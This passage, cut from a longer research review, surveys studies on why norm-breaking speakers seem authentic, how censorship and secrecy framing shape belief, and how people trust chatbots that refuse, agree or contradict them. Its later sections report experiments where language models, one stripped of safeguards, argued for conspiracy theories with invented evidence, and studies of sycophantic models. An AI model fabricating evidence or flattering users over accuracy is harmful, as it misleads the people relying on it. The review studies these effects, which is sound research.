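In their first study, 424 people read about an election for student president at a college that had banned alcohol. After a sham personality test, the researchers told each participant that their personality type matched that of one of the two candidates. The incumbent supported the ban and cited research linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault. His challenger, an outsider, replied that the research had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This was true in one version of the story, but in the other, participants had already learned that it was false, and the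 challenger also made a sexist remark about the people who had done the research.

The researchers also varied whether the incumbent deserved his position. Some participants read that he had ignored a student's plea for help with financial aid and that the debate's moderator knew him. Others read that he had gone out of his way to help the student. Everyone then rated the challenger's authenticity from 1 to 7.

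When the incumbent looked self-serving, participants on the challenger's side rated the challenger's authenticity at 5.61 if he lied and made the sexist remark, and 3.68 if he told the truth. When the incumbent looked public-spirited, they rated the truthful challenger higher, at 4.46 compared with 3.46 for the liar. Participants who shared the incumbent's personality type never rated the liar as more authentic than the truthful challenger.

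Part of the large gap arose because the truthful candidate scored lower when the incumbent looked corrupt (3.68) than when he did not (4.46). Perhaps a mild objection to a crooked system looked half-hearted. The researchers also ran versions with only the lie or only the sexist remark. Either one alone made the challenger seem more authentic when the system looked unfair, but the effect was smaller than with both together.

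In a second study, with 400 people, the group with the grievance was an established one, and the candidate who opposed the ban was the incumbent. In one version, a new dean was willing to consider a ban that newcomers wanted, and a group of alumni accused the college of betraying its traditions. Participants on the incumbent's side rated him at 5.22 if he lied and 4.71 if he told the truth. When the college stood by its traditions, they rated him at 3.68 if he lied and 4.72 if he told the truth. Lying raised his rating by only half a point when the college was accused of betrayal, compared with almost two points in the first study, but the reversal was just as clear.

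Hahl and colleagues deliberately measured authenticity separately from sincerity. In earlier work, members of the team had combined the two into one scale, but a voter who knows that a candidate is lying can hardly call him sincere. Such voters may use "authentic" to mean that he is truly on their side. In the first study, the lying challenger's own supporters rated him far more authentic than the truthful one but slightly less considerate (3.07 against 3.36), so they were not simply excusing everything he did.

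The researchers found something similar among real voters after the 2016 presidential election. They showed 402 people Donald Trump's tweet that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming, and told them it was false. Of the 186 Trump voters, 69% rated the statement as clearly false, yet 62% rated Trump as highly authentic. They rated his sincerity significantly lower than his authenticity. Those who saw the tweet as a challenge to the elite tended to find him more authentic. The sample was not representative, and people who have just read that a statement is false may feel obliged to rate it as false.

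The political scientist Diana Mutz, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American's *Honest Liars* that she would hesitate to generalise from imaginary student elections to the American public. Her worry is fair, because participants had no stake in the alcohol ban and had known their "side" for only a few minutes. Still, it is striking that such weak loyalty was enough to produce the effect. The pattern was also similar for men and women and for Trump and Clinton voters, although those subgroups were small.

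### Listeners who share the prejudice

Listeners may also find a speaker authentic because he says something they would like to say themselves. White and Crandall (2022), in *Perceived authenticity as a vicarious justification for prejudice*, propose that calling a prejudiced remark "authentic" lets people defend it without openly agreeing with it. Their measure is closer to honesty than Rosenblum and colleagues' because it averages ratings of how far the speaker was being "true to themselves", "honest", "authentic" and "genuine".

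In the first study, 126 people rated negative comments about Muslims, politicians, pizza, cookies and the beach. The more prejudiced they were against Muslims, the more authentic they found the anti-Muslim comments. Their prejudice against Muslims didn't predict how authentic they found the comments about politicians, so they weren't simply finding any negative comment more authentic. The link between disliking politicians and finding anti-politician comments authentic was weaker and could have been due to chance.

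If people call a remark "authentic" to excuse it, we would expect them to do so mainly when the remark is unacceptable. To test this, White and Crandall asked 198 people to list reasons why someone might be fat. They told half to write whatever came to mind and the other half not to blame fat people, because doing so was a sign of prejudice. Participants then read answers supposedly written by earlier participants, such as "they're too lazy to exercise".

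When the rules allowed blame, participants' dislike of fat people was unrelated to how authentic they found these answers. When the rules forbade it, participants rated the answers about a third of a point more authentic for each extra point of dislike on a seven-point scale. The pattern was similar in a repeat with 201 people. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant in the repeat alone, but it was when the researchers combined the two studies.

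The published regression for the first of these studies also implies that, to people with little dislike of fat people, the blaming answers seemed less authentic when the rules forbade them than when the rules allowed them. Prejudiced listeners still saw the speaker as genuine even when the rules forbade the answers.

White and Crandall also tested a simpler explanation, that prejudiced people think their prejudice is common, so they assume that anyone who voices it means it. In a study of 211 people, they told some that prejudice against transgender people was very common among users of the survey website and told others that it was very rare. This greatly changed participants' estimates of how common it was, but had no clear effect on how authentic they found a hostile comment about transgender people.

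The taboo explanation also has a weakness. In a study at the University of Kansas, students who disliked the rival Kansas State University found insults about its students more authentic, and this link between dislike and perceived authenticity was at least as strong as the one for prejudice against illegal immigrants. White and Crandall did not measure how acceptable those insults were, but mocking a rival college is hardly taboo. Agreeing with a remark may make it sound authentic even when it needs no excuse.

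### Does swearing go with honesty?

These experiments varied what a speaker said and recorded what listeners thought, so they can't show whether people who break norms of speech are actually more honest. Researchers have argued over whether people who swear are.

In *Frankly, We Do Give a Damn*, Feldman, Lian and colleagues (2017) reported that people who swear more are more honest. In one study, they compared people's swearing with their scores on a Lie scale, a questionnaire on which people can claim to behave more virtuously than almost anyone does. In another, they looked for linguistic signs of deception in 73,789 Facebook profiles. In a third, they found that American states with more swearing scored higher on indexes of integrity. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Well, Son of a Biscuit* notes, they cautioned that their results were correlational and did not mean that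 people who swear more are less likely to do something seriously unethical.

De Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Honest people tend to use less—not more—profanity*, dispute the first study, in which Feldman and colleagues treated a high score on the Lie scale as a sign of lying. But when people have nothing to gain from looking good, as in an anonymous survey, those who claim to behave well may be telling the truth. De Vries and colleagues cite evidence that high scores go with more honesty in these conditions, which would reverse the first study's conclusion.

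They also analysed two datasets in which people had said whether they ever swore. Those who swore more got lower ratings for honesty and humility from people who knew them, and cheated more when they had the chance. This is better evidence than the Lie scale because only the swearing was self-reported. The objection doesn't affect the Facebook and state comparisons, but both are indirect. A state's integrity index is little evidence that the people who swear there are the honest ones. On balance, there is no good reason to treat swearing as a sign of honesty.

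Readers respond favourably to a little swearing. In *The Power of Profanity*, Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher (2022) found that people rated product reviews with a swear word as more helpful than reviews without one. Calling a dishwasher "damn quiet" conveyed something about both the reviewer and the dishwasher. The effect disappeared when a review contained many swear words.

### Who grants authenticity to whom

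Agreeing with a speaker affects how people judge the speaker about as much as politically incorrect wording does. In Rosenblum and colleagues' fifth experiment, participants who agreed with a senator's position scored the senator's openness to influence at 3.39, and those who disagreed scored it at 3.88. That gap is slightly larger than the one between politically incorrect and politically correct wording. The politically incorrect wording made about the same difference whether or not participants agreed with the senator.

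The effect does not always depend on political sympathy. In a supplementary experiment, Rosenblum and colleagues had 402 people read a statement that called fat people either "obese individuals" or "fatties". Liberals and conservatives view this group similarly. The cruder word made the speaker seem less open to influence, and readers' political views made no clear difference. White and Crandall's results suggest that personal dislike of fat people might have made a difference, but Rosenblum and colleagues examined only politics in this experiment.

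A speaker who breaks a norm can seem harder to influence, even to listeners who dislike what they hear. Listeners are most likely to also see the speaker as honest or as a champion of their cause when they agree with the speaker, have little sympathy for the people insulted, or distrust the institution whose rules the speaker is breaking. These conditions depend on the listener and can change while the speaker's words and honesty stay the same. The speakers in these experiments were human, or participants believed they were. If people judge chatbots the same way, including those that developers design to sound blunt, two raters could disagree about how honest an answer seems because they feel differently about the people or institutions it attacks.

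## Do people believe information more when it is called secret, censored or forbidden?

The phrase "doctors will not tell you this" hints that information is being suppressed, but it doesn't break a rule in front of an audience, as a senator does when she says "illegals". Experiments on censorship and secrecy support a narrower conclusion than the popular view that such hints make a claim more believable, partly because the experiments measure different things. Some measure how much people want the information, others how far they believe it or agree with it, and a few how well they reason about it. People may be eager to read something marked "secret" and still not believe it.

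### Reactance and balance

Psychologists have two main explanations for how people respond to a ban. The first is reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966. Banning a speech threatens the audience's freedom to hear it and to hold the view it defends, so people should both want to hear it more and move towards its position. On this account, it doesn't matter who imposed the ban, because any censor takes away the same freedom.

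The rival explanation is balance theory, which Fritz Heider set out in 1958. It holds that people want their attitudes to be consistent, including by agreeing with people they like and disagreeing with people they dislike. A censor who bans a speech reveals a view on its subject. People who dislike the censor should therefore move towards the banned position, and people who like the censor should move away from it.

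Reactance theory and balance theory both predict that people will move towards a censored message if they dislike the censor. In 1971, Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones told students that a dean had banned a speech they were about to hear. The students moved towards the speech's position whether or not they had agreed with it before. The researchers attributed this to reactance, but balance theory would also predict it if the students disliked the dean.

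Worchel and Arnold tried to settle the matter in 1973 by varying whether students liked the censor. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, recount that students moved towards the banned speech's position whether or not they liked the censor, as reactance predicts. But students who were told that the experimenter would ignore the ban and play the speech behaved as balance theory predicts. Compared with students who knew of no ban, those who disliked the censor wanted to hear the speech more and agreed with it more, while those who liked the censor wanted to hear it less and agreed with it less.

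Forbidden-knowledge framing is more like that last situation than a real ban. Someone who reads "doctors will not tell you this" gets the information in the next sentence, so they have lost no freedom to win back. If the 1973 result carries over, their reaction should depend mostly on what they think of doctors.

### A speech that nobody heard

Worchel and colleagues then asked whether a censor could ever succeed. They recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina to hear a taped speech. Some expected it to argue that universities should never allow police on campus, a view most students rejected. Others expected it to argue that mixed dormitories are good for university life, which most students accepted. The experimenter then said he could not play the tape because an organisation had objected to it.

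The organisation was either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right group they disliked. In half the sessions, the experimenter added that the organisation had just completed a two-year study of the issue, which made it seem more expert. Students in the control groups expected to hear the tape and knew of no ban.

The ban made students keener to hear the speech in seven of the eight conditions. On a scale where 1 meant wanting to hear it very much and 21 very little, the averages in those seven ranged from 4.81 to 5.86. The control group for the dormitory speech averaged 10.46. In the eighth condition, the liked, expert organisation banned the speech against campus police. Those students averaged 13.86, which made them significantly less keen than students who knew of no ban.

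A second experimenter, who did not know what each group had heard, then asked for the students' opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. The table shows how far they agreed with the speech's position, again on a scale from 1 to 21 where low numbers mean agreement.

| Who banned the speech | No police on campus | Mixed dormitories are good |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 16.44 | 7.21 |
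| Liked organisation, expert | 17.52 | 5.00 |
| Liked organisation, not expert | 12.42 | 4.86 |
| Disliked organisation, expert | 10.95 | 5.42 |
| Disliked organisation, not expert | 11.50 | 4.99 |

In three of the four police conditions, the ban moved students from clearly disagreeing that universities should keep the police out to near the middle of the scale. The liked expert's ban had no detectable effect on opinion, since the difference between 17.52 and 16.44 could be due to chance. Students who expected the dormitory speech already agreed with it, and after the ban they agreed somewhat more.

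Balance theory predicts that a ban by the YM-YWCA, which students liked, would move them away from the speech. In three of the four YM-YWCA conditions they moved towards it, which favours reactance. Only the condition in which an expert YM-YWCA banned an unpopular view appears to fit balance theory, and it differed from the non-expert version in more than expertise. The supposed experts had asked the experimenter to hold the speech back only until they had finished analysing their results, so students may have seen this as a delay rather than a ban. However, students did not think the expert YM-YWCA had a better reason for its ban than the non-expert one. Worchel and colleagues conclude that people react to the loss of freedom itself and pay little attention to the censor's justification.

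The experiment was small, with six groups of students in each condition, and it measured sympathy for a position, not belief in information. Students heard no speaker and no arguments, so they couldn't judge a speaker's credibility. The experiment shows that a ban can make an opinion more attractive, but not whether someone who hears a claim about PSA tests or vaccines will think it more likely to be true because somebody tried to suppress it.

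### Headlines that nobody is allowed to talk about

Victoria Parker and colleagues tested that more directly in *Alluring or Alarming?*, a set of three studies. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes them in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*. In the first study, 1,000 liberals and conservatives read headlines about the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, alternative treatments for it and the risks of vaccines. Some saw versions that included phrases such as "the information NO ONE is allowed to talk about", while others saw neutral versions. Everyone rated how attractive, believable and censored the headlines seemed.

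Liberals found the headlines less attractive and less believable when they were presented as forbidden than when they were presented neutrally. Conservatives rated both versions highly. The framing therefore widened the gap between the two groups without making either believe the headlines more, which is evidence against the idea that forbidden information is generally more credible.

The conservatives' result is harder to interpret than the liberals'. Conservatives thought the headlines were more censored than liberals did, even in the neutral versions, so a plain headline about vaccine risks may already have felt like forbidden knowledge to them. They may also have believed the headlines too strongly from the start for their belief to rise much. All three topics fit conservative suspicions about the pandemic, so liberals might respond differently to a headline about research that an oil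 company had suppressed.

In the second study, 390 people imagined that somebody had censored information on the same topics and said what they would conclude. Liberals tended to assume the information was false or harmful, while conservatives tended to assume powerful people were suppressing something valuable. Reactance alone can't explain why the two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same ban, but balance theory can if they had different opinions of the likely censor.

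The third study tested the reasoning of 973 participants. They read an invented headline about vaccine risks, framed as either censored or neutral, and then an article with figures that did not support it. Seeing this required comparing proportions. In a made-up example, 60 of 300 vaccinated patients and 25 of 100 unvaccinated patients develop severe symptoms. The vaccinated group has more severe cases but a lower risk, 20% against 25%. A reader who compares only the 60 cases with the 25 would wrongly conclude that the vaccinated are at greater risk.

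Conservatives who had seen the censored version were more likely to conclude, wrongly, that vaccination raised the risk of severe symptoms, while conservatives who had seen the neutral version and liberals who had seen either were more likely to read the figures correctly. Both groups of conservatives had the same figures, so the framing probably caused the difference between them.

This harm differs from raised belief, and ratings of how believable a headline looks could miss it. The result also conflicts with Petty and colleagues' tuition experiment, in which an unexpected position helped students judge the arguments better. Perhaps conservatives who read the forbidden headline thought they already knew what the figures would show and accepted the first interpretation that fit their expectation.

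### When a ban is evidence

Liberals and conservatives may both have been right to treat censorship as informative, given what they believed about the censor. Bayes' rule shows why. Imagine a listener who gives a rumour about a factory accident a 30% chance of being true and then discovers that the authorities have deleted it. If the listener thinks these authorities delete 40% of true stories about accidents, because they are embarrassing, and only 10% of false ones, then

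P(true | deleted) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.19 ≈ 0.63.

Another listener might think that the authorities delete 5% of true stories and 40% of false ones, as a competent fact-checking team might. For this listener, the same deletion lowers the chance that the rumour is true from 30% to 5%. The numbers are invented, but both listeners calculate correctly and reach different conclusions because they disagree about the censor's purpose.

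The calculation assumes that the story was actually deleted. A headline writer can say that about any story, and if writers say it equally often about true and false ones, the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. Raising it to 63% on the headline writer's word alone is contrarian bias, and lowering it to 5% is the opposite error. A low opinion of the censor also doesn't excuse the misreading in Parker's third study, because the figures were on the page.

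Evidence from China fits the first listener. In an online survey experiment there, Wong and Liang found that people thought a news item more credible when they believed that the state had censored it. Awareness of censorship also made people less willing to ask the government for help. Wong and Liang argue that citizens take censorship as a sign that the government can't fix the problem it is hiding. If so, believing the news would be a sensible response to what people know about the censor, and wouldn't require an urge to rebel. People who already find a damaging story credible may also be quicker to assume that the state would censor it, which could explain part of the link.

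Not everyone who lives under censorship distrusts it. In interviews for *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025), a participant who had experienced censorship in Saudi Arabia praised the country for censoring misinformation during the pandemic. One from Turkey described social media platforms removing content that was true but inconvenient. An American counted paywalls on academic studies as censorship because they stop people from checking what they read online. These individual opinions don't show how common each view is, but they suggest that a researcher who asks people about "censored" information should find out which censor they have in mind.

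Redactions can make an official document less persuasive. In *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues gave people official documents that rebutted a well-known conspiracy theory. Some people saw documents with apparent redactions, and others saw the same documents without them. The unredacted documents reduced belief in the conspiracy, while the redacted ones reduced it less or not at all. Weakening a rebuttal in this way is a more modest effect than persuading readers of a conspiracy they had never considered.

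Restrictions on speech may also affect beliefs about matters that nobody has censored. *Conspiracy beliefs are higher in societies with lower freedom of speech* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on five studies that found more belief in conspiracies in societies with less free speech. Societies differ in many other ways, so that comparison alone would prove little. But the researchers also experimentally lowered people's perception of their freedom of speech, and this increased their conspiracy beliefs. One explanation is that people who think others can't speak freely have less reason to be reassured by a lack of evidence for a plot.

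### Secrets that the powerful use themselves

A censor suppresses a claim because of what it might do to an audience, often while denouncing it as false, whereas a government that classifies a report usually intends to rely on it. A reader might reasonably guess that a document is worth having if the people in charge keep it to themselves and base decisions on it.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people use secrecy as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, for judging the quality of information. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, people read documents supposedly from the US State Department and the National Security Council, and judged the information to be of higher quality when the documents were secret.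 The third found the same for a National Security Council document, and people also thought better of others' decisions when they were based on secret information.

These results come closest to the popular view that hidden information seems better. They concern the quality and weight people assign to information, though, and an American foreign policy document is a favourable case because intelligence agencies do hold information that newspapers lack. But officials also classify documents to protect a source or avoid embarrassment, and neither reason makes the contents more accurate. A secret report may consist of one informer's guess. Secrecy can also make errors harder to find, because outside experts never see the documents.

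Given the last result, an official who defends a decision by citing secret intelligence may gain approval for it, even though the public can't check whether the intelligence was any good. "I have seen the data, but I can't share it" could work the same way for a company, although Travers and colleagues did not test that.

A conspiracy theorist who offers "leaked" documents can benefit from both secrecy and censorship. The supposed leak makes the documents look like material that insiders use, and the supposed cover-up gives people who distrust those insiders another reason to believe the documents. The classification stamp might still impress readers who trust the insiders, so a leak could persuade a wider audience than a complaint about censorship. No experiment described here separates these effects, but they imply that "secret" and "banned" shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

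### People who decline to answer

Secrecy can make a document seem more credible, but it can also make a person seem less trustworthy. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) found in seven experiments that observers think badly of people who choose not to reveal something about themselves. In one experiment, described in *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016), 178 people played employers choosing between two job applicants. One applicant admitted to having received an F, the lowest possible grade, and the other declined to answer the question about grades. The silent applicant couldn't have done worse than an F, yet 89% of the employers chose the one who admitted to it. They assumed that both had probably failed, but they found the silent applicant less trustworthy.

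In another experiment, 126 people chose between two potential dates. One admitted to not usually telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease, and the other declined to answer the question. Most people (64%) preferred the first. Their preference is a poor guide to choosing a date, because that person had admitted deceiving partners about something that could harm them.

John and colleagues found that the penalty arises when people choose to hide something, because others then trust them less. It applies even when the hidden fact would be flattering, such as having given blood. People do not anticipate it. When 103 participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were asked about drugs on a job application, 70% chose not to answer. A similar number of people playing employers preferred an applicant who answered yes.

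If people always punished silence this way, keeping quiet would rarely help. Economists have a classic argument for this. If restaurants can choose whether to display their hygiene grade, those with an A will display it, so customers will assume that a restaurant with no sign has a B or worse. Restaurants with a B then gain by displaying theirs, followed by those with a C, until only restaurants with the worst grade have no sign, and customers know it.

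In an experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin found that people receiving information were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. Senders were, on average, right about how receivers would react, and they did better by holding back unfavourable information.

The two findings are compatible because John and colleagues mostly measured whom people trusted or preferred. A person can distrust someone for keeping quiet and still assume that what they are hiding is less bad than it is. How noticeable the silence is may also matter. The employers saw an applicant who declined to answer a direct question alongside one who had answered it, while a customer walking past a restaurant may never notice that there is no sign.

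### What this means for a chatbot that refuses

A chatbot's refusal is a conspicuous silence, so it could make users trust the chatbot less even when refusing is right. The comparison with job applicants is imperfect, because they were hiding facts about themselves and a chatbot that won't explain how to make a poison is not. The experiments on personal disclosure apply more naturally when a user asks the chatbot about itself, for example what instructions its developer has given it.

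Two experiments have compared people's reactions to different chatbot responses, though neither was mainly about trust. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate pre-written answers to questions that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. Some answers were complete. Others were flat refusals, refusals with a reason, or offers of a related topic instead. A further type was deliberately vague or incomplete but looked cooperative, with no mention that anything had been withheld.

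People liked complete answers best, even when the researchers had asked them to imagine a harmful purpose. They rated flat refusals worst and, among the responses that withheld something, preferred the vague ones. Flat refusals scored lower than complete answers on helpfulness, satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and transparency, and the drop for vague answers was less than half as large. People may have valued the general information in the vague answers. Still, they rated flat refusals as less transparent, although "I can't answer that" is open about withholding something. A vague answer that looks complete can leave the user falsely believing that there is nothing more to say.

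People can also be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each judged 18 responses to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Depending on the condition, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and about half of the answers were false. People were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

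Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When the chatbot refused twice, saying that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. People did not think the chatbot's other answers were more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. Inferring that they were would be reasonable for a speaker who stays silent when unsure, but it would have been wrong here because half of the answers were false whether or not the chatbot refused.

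Nahar and colleagues studied a chatbot that was "unable" to answer, which sounds like a limitation, whereas the penalty for human silence arises when people choose to hide something. "I can't discuss that" sounds more like a choice, but users could attribute it to the chatbot, the company behind it or the law, and might trust each to a different degree. A user who asks about vaccine risks and trusts the developer may take a refusal as a warning about bad information, much as liberals took the censored headlines, while one who distrusts the developer may conclude that there is something worth finding and look for it elsewhere. Some language models do suppress facts, so the suspicious user will sometimes be right.

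## Do people trust chatbots more when they contradict accepted views?

A chatbot that argues against the official account of vaccine risks gives users more to judge than one that refuses to discuss the subject. If people judged chatbots the way some voters judge politicians, they might trust a defiant one more. Only one large set of experiments comes close to testing this, and it found a small gain in trust that has several possible explanations besides defiance. When a chatbot contradicts the user instead of an authority, people mostly trust it less.

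### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour, and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, who then had a short text conversation with a language model instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. In most of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence for its side.

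A conspiracy theory contradicts the publicly accepted account of an event, so a model that argues for one is making a contrarian claim. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through extra training. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these changes could be due to chance. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards its position, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

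Participants also rated the model, and said before and after the conversation how far they trusted AI technologies like ChatGPT in general.

| Measure | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in trust in AI (seven-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Gave information they had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
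| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased to biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

People rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories better on every measure except bias, where the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o and gave similar ratings. The gap in trust was about as large as before, but this time it could have been due to chance.

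One passage in the paper conflicts with these results. It pools all conversations in which the model followed its instructions, across the four experiments, and reports that participants rated the models that argued against the theories higher, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.09 for trust. Yet in their discussion, Costello and colleagues write that participants preferred the models that promoted the theories. The last two experiments would have had to strongly reverse the earlier pattern to produce the pooled result, so the two groups may have been swapped in this passage. Until the researchers clarify this, the advantage in trust is best treated as a finding from the first experiment, with weaker support from the second.

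### Was it the defiance that people liked?

Even in the first experiment, most of the gain in trust did not come from contradicting the accepted view. People whose model defended that view also came to trust AI more, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. A fluent and well-informed conversation may be enough to produce such a rise. Trust rose by 0.15 points more among people whose model contradicted the accepted view.

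Costello and colleagues suggest that agreement explains part of the preference. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for the theory supported their judgment, while one that argued against it challenged them. The ratings of how adversarial the model seemed fit this explanation, because they differed more than any other ratings relative to their spread. But participants were also partly sceptical. They had written down reasons for doubt as well as for belief, and their average starting rating was only 55 out of 100, so a model that argued against the theory was also agreeing with their doubts.

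The bias ratings also suggest that participants did not feel strongly contradicted. In the political chatbot research described at the start of this report, people saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. By contrast, participants in this study rated both models as about equally biased, as we might expect from people who had not yet taken a side.

Invented evidence may also explain why the model scored higher for new information when it argued for a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 26.5% of its factual claims for a conspiracy theory were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against one. In the second, the figures were 22.8% and 4.5%. An invented fact is new to everyone who hears it. Or the higher score may just reflect how unfamiliar the case for a conspiracy theory is, since many people will already know the usual reasons for thinking that astronauts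 landed on the Moon. Either way, people can find an answer new and interesting without thinking it especially honest.

Participants did not rate the model that contradicted the official account as less biased than the model that defended it. They should have if contradicting the account had made the model look independent, so this is the best evidence in the study against the idea that the extra trust came from contradicting the official account. It is not conclusive, because people can think a source is biased but honest, and the researchers did not ask about honesty or authenticity.

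Related experiments suggest that what a model presents as evidence matters more than how independent it seems. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory and talked to a model that argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version. It fell by similar amounts when the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points) and when they presented the conversation as a debate (11.9 points). But when they told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the model still said the theory was false.

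These comparisons could only detect large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so seeming neutral may still help a little. People who already trusted AI more were more easily persuaded, but even those with fairly low trust changed their minds by more than 10 points. The researchers did not run the same comparisons with a model that promoted conspiracy theories. If people respond to such a model in the same way, the 13.6-point rise in belief came mostly from the supposed facts it supplied rather than the appeal of dissent.

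### What happened when the model had to tell the truth

Costello and colleagues' third experiment supports that reading. In it, 818 people talked with models that had been told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Models told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by just 4.6 points, while those told to argue against one still lowered belief by 11.0. The increase was smaller than before partly because, in 15% of conversations, the model did not promote the theory as instructed, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When the model did promote the theory, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as when it could invent things.

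The remaining effect is a reason not to judge answers one fact at a time. A model can pick out true details that sound suspicious, leave out the context and let the user draw a false conclusion, as in the PSA example with "doctors will not tell you this".

Participants gave up their new beliefs easily. At the end of the first experiment, those whose model had promoted a theory read that it might have used false information, then talked to a fresh model that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction worked even though people who saw the first model as a brave truth-teller might have taken it as an attempt to silence that model. But participants had held the stronger belief for only a few minutes, and committed believers might react differently.

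In the fourth experiment, the researchers had 1,272 people each talk to one of four newer models and write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

People were much more reluctant to repeat a conspiracy theory in public than to believe it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of participants who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance, and Gemini produced no detectable rise. Participants may have found the model convincing, but not enough to risk their reputations on what it told them.

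### Contradicting the user costs trust

Many questions have no official view for a chatbot to contradict, so it can only agree or disagree with the person it is talking to. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the UK for their opinion on a contested question, such as whether to tax the rich more. Each person then discussed it for a few minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against.

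People trusted the chatbot more when it shared their opinion. The more strongly they favoured a proposal, the more they trusted a chatbot that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and the less they trusted one that argued against it (−0.24). They also found a chatbot that shared their opinion more competent, warmer and more persuasive.

However, people's opinions moved further after they talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them. Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time whatever happens in between. Still, there is no sign that the chatbots people called persuasive were the ones that changed their minds.

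The chatbot in that experiment had a fixed position, which users happened to share or not. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, using a chatbot that opposed whatever they said, one that supported it, or one that gave an argument for each side. On a seven-point scale, students trusted the opposing chatbot least, at 4.56, compared with 5.17 for the supportive one and 5.49 for the balanced one.

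Of the students who used the opposing chatbot, 59% also changed their stated position, compared with 31% of those who used the balanced chatbot and 33% of those who used the supportive one, though only the difference from the balanced chatbot was clearly more than chance. Many students praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning. But because it had to oppose whatever they said, it could switch sides when they did, and one student called it unreliable for that reason. The British voters described earlier had a similar complaint about politicians who drop their promises. A chatbot that contradicts everything has no view of its own, so its disagreement doesn't show independence. The study was small and used GPT-3.5, a model far behind current ones.

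The measure closest to perceived honesty comes from Cheng and colleagues' work on personal advice, discussed earlier. Their moral trust scale asked, among other things, whether the model was truthful, was genuine and had integrity. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. People rated the model that took their side about 9% higher on moral trust and about 8% higher on trust in its competence. Some praised it for its honest assessment, and its users mentioned objectivity about as often as users of the other model.

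The comparison exaggerates the appeal of agreement, because the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A tactful adviser who saw fault on both sides might have lost less trust, or none.

When Cheng and colleagues published their study in *Science* in 2026, they added an experiment in which 801 people read identical replies, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Replies that took the reader's side made readers feel more in the right, and the label made no clear difference to this effect. This is some evidence that people respond to agreement from a chatbot much as they do to agreement from a person, at least when judging their own behaviour.

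In the earlier experiment with forum disputes, participants can't have placed extra trust in the flattering replies because those replies contradicted the forum's verdict. The same publication reports that participants did not know the verdict.

Naveed and Fain found that making a model more agreeable than usual did not significantly increase people's trust in it or their satisfaction with using it. They compared the ordinary version with their accuracy-first version and two versions instructed to be more agreeable, the more extreme of which put agreement ahead of factual accuracy. On one standard test, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the most agreeable one. Perhaps people notice when a chatbot disagrees more than they are used to, but gain little when it agrees more than usual.

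### When agreement looks like flattery

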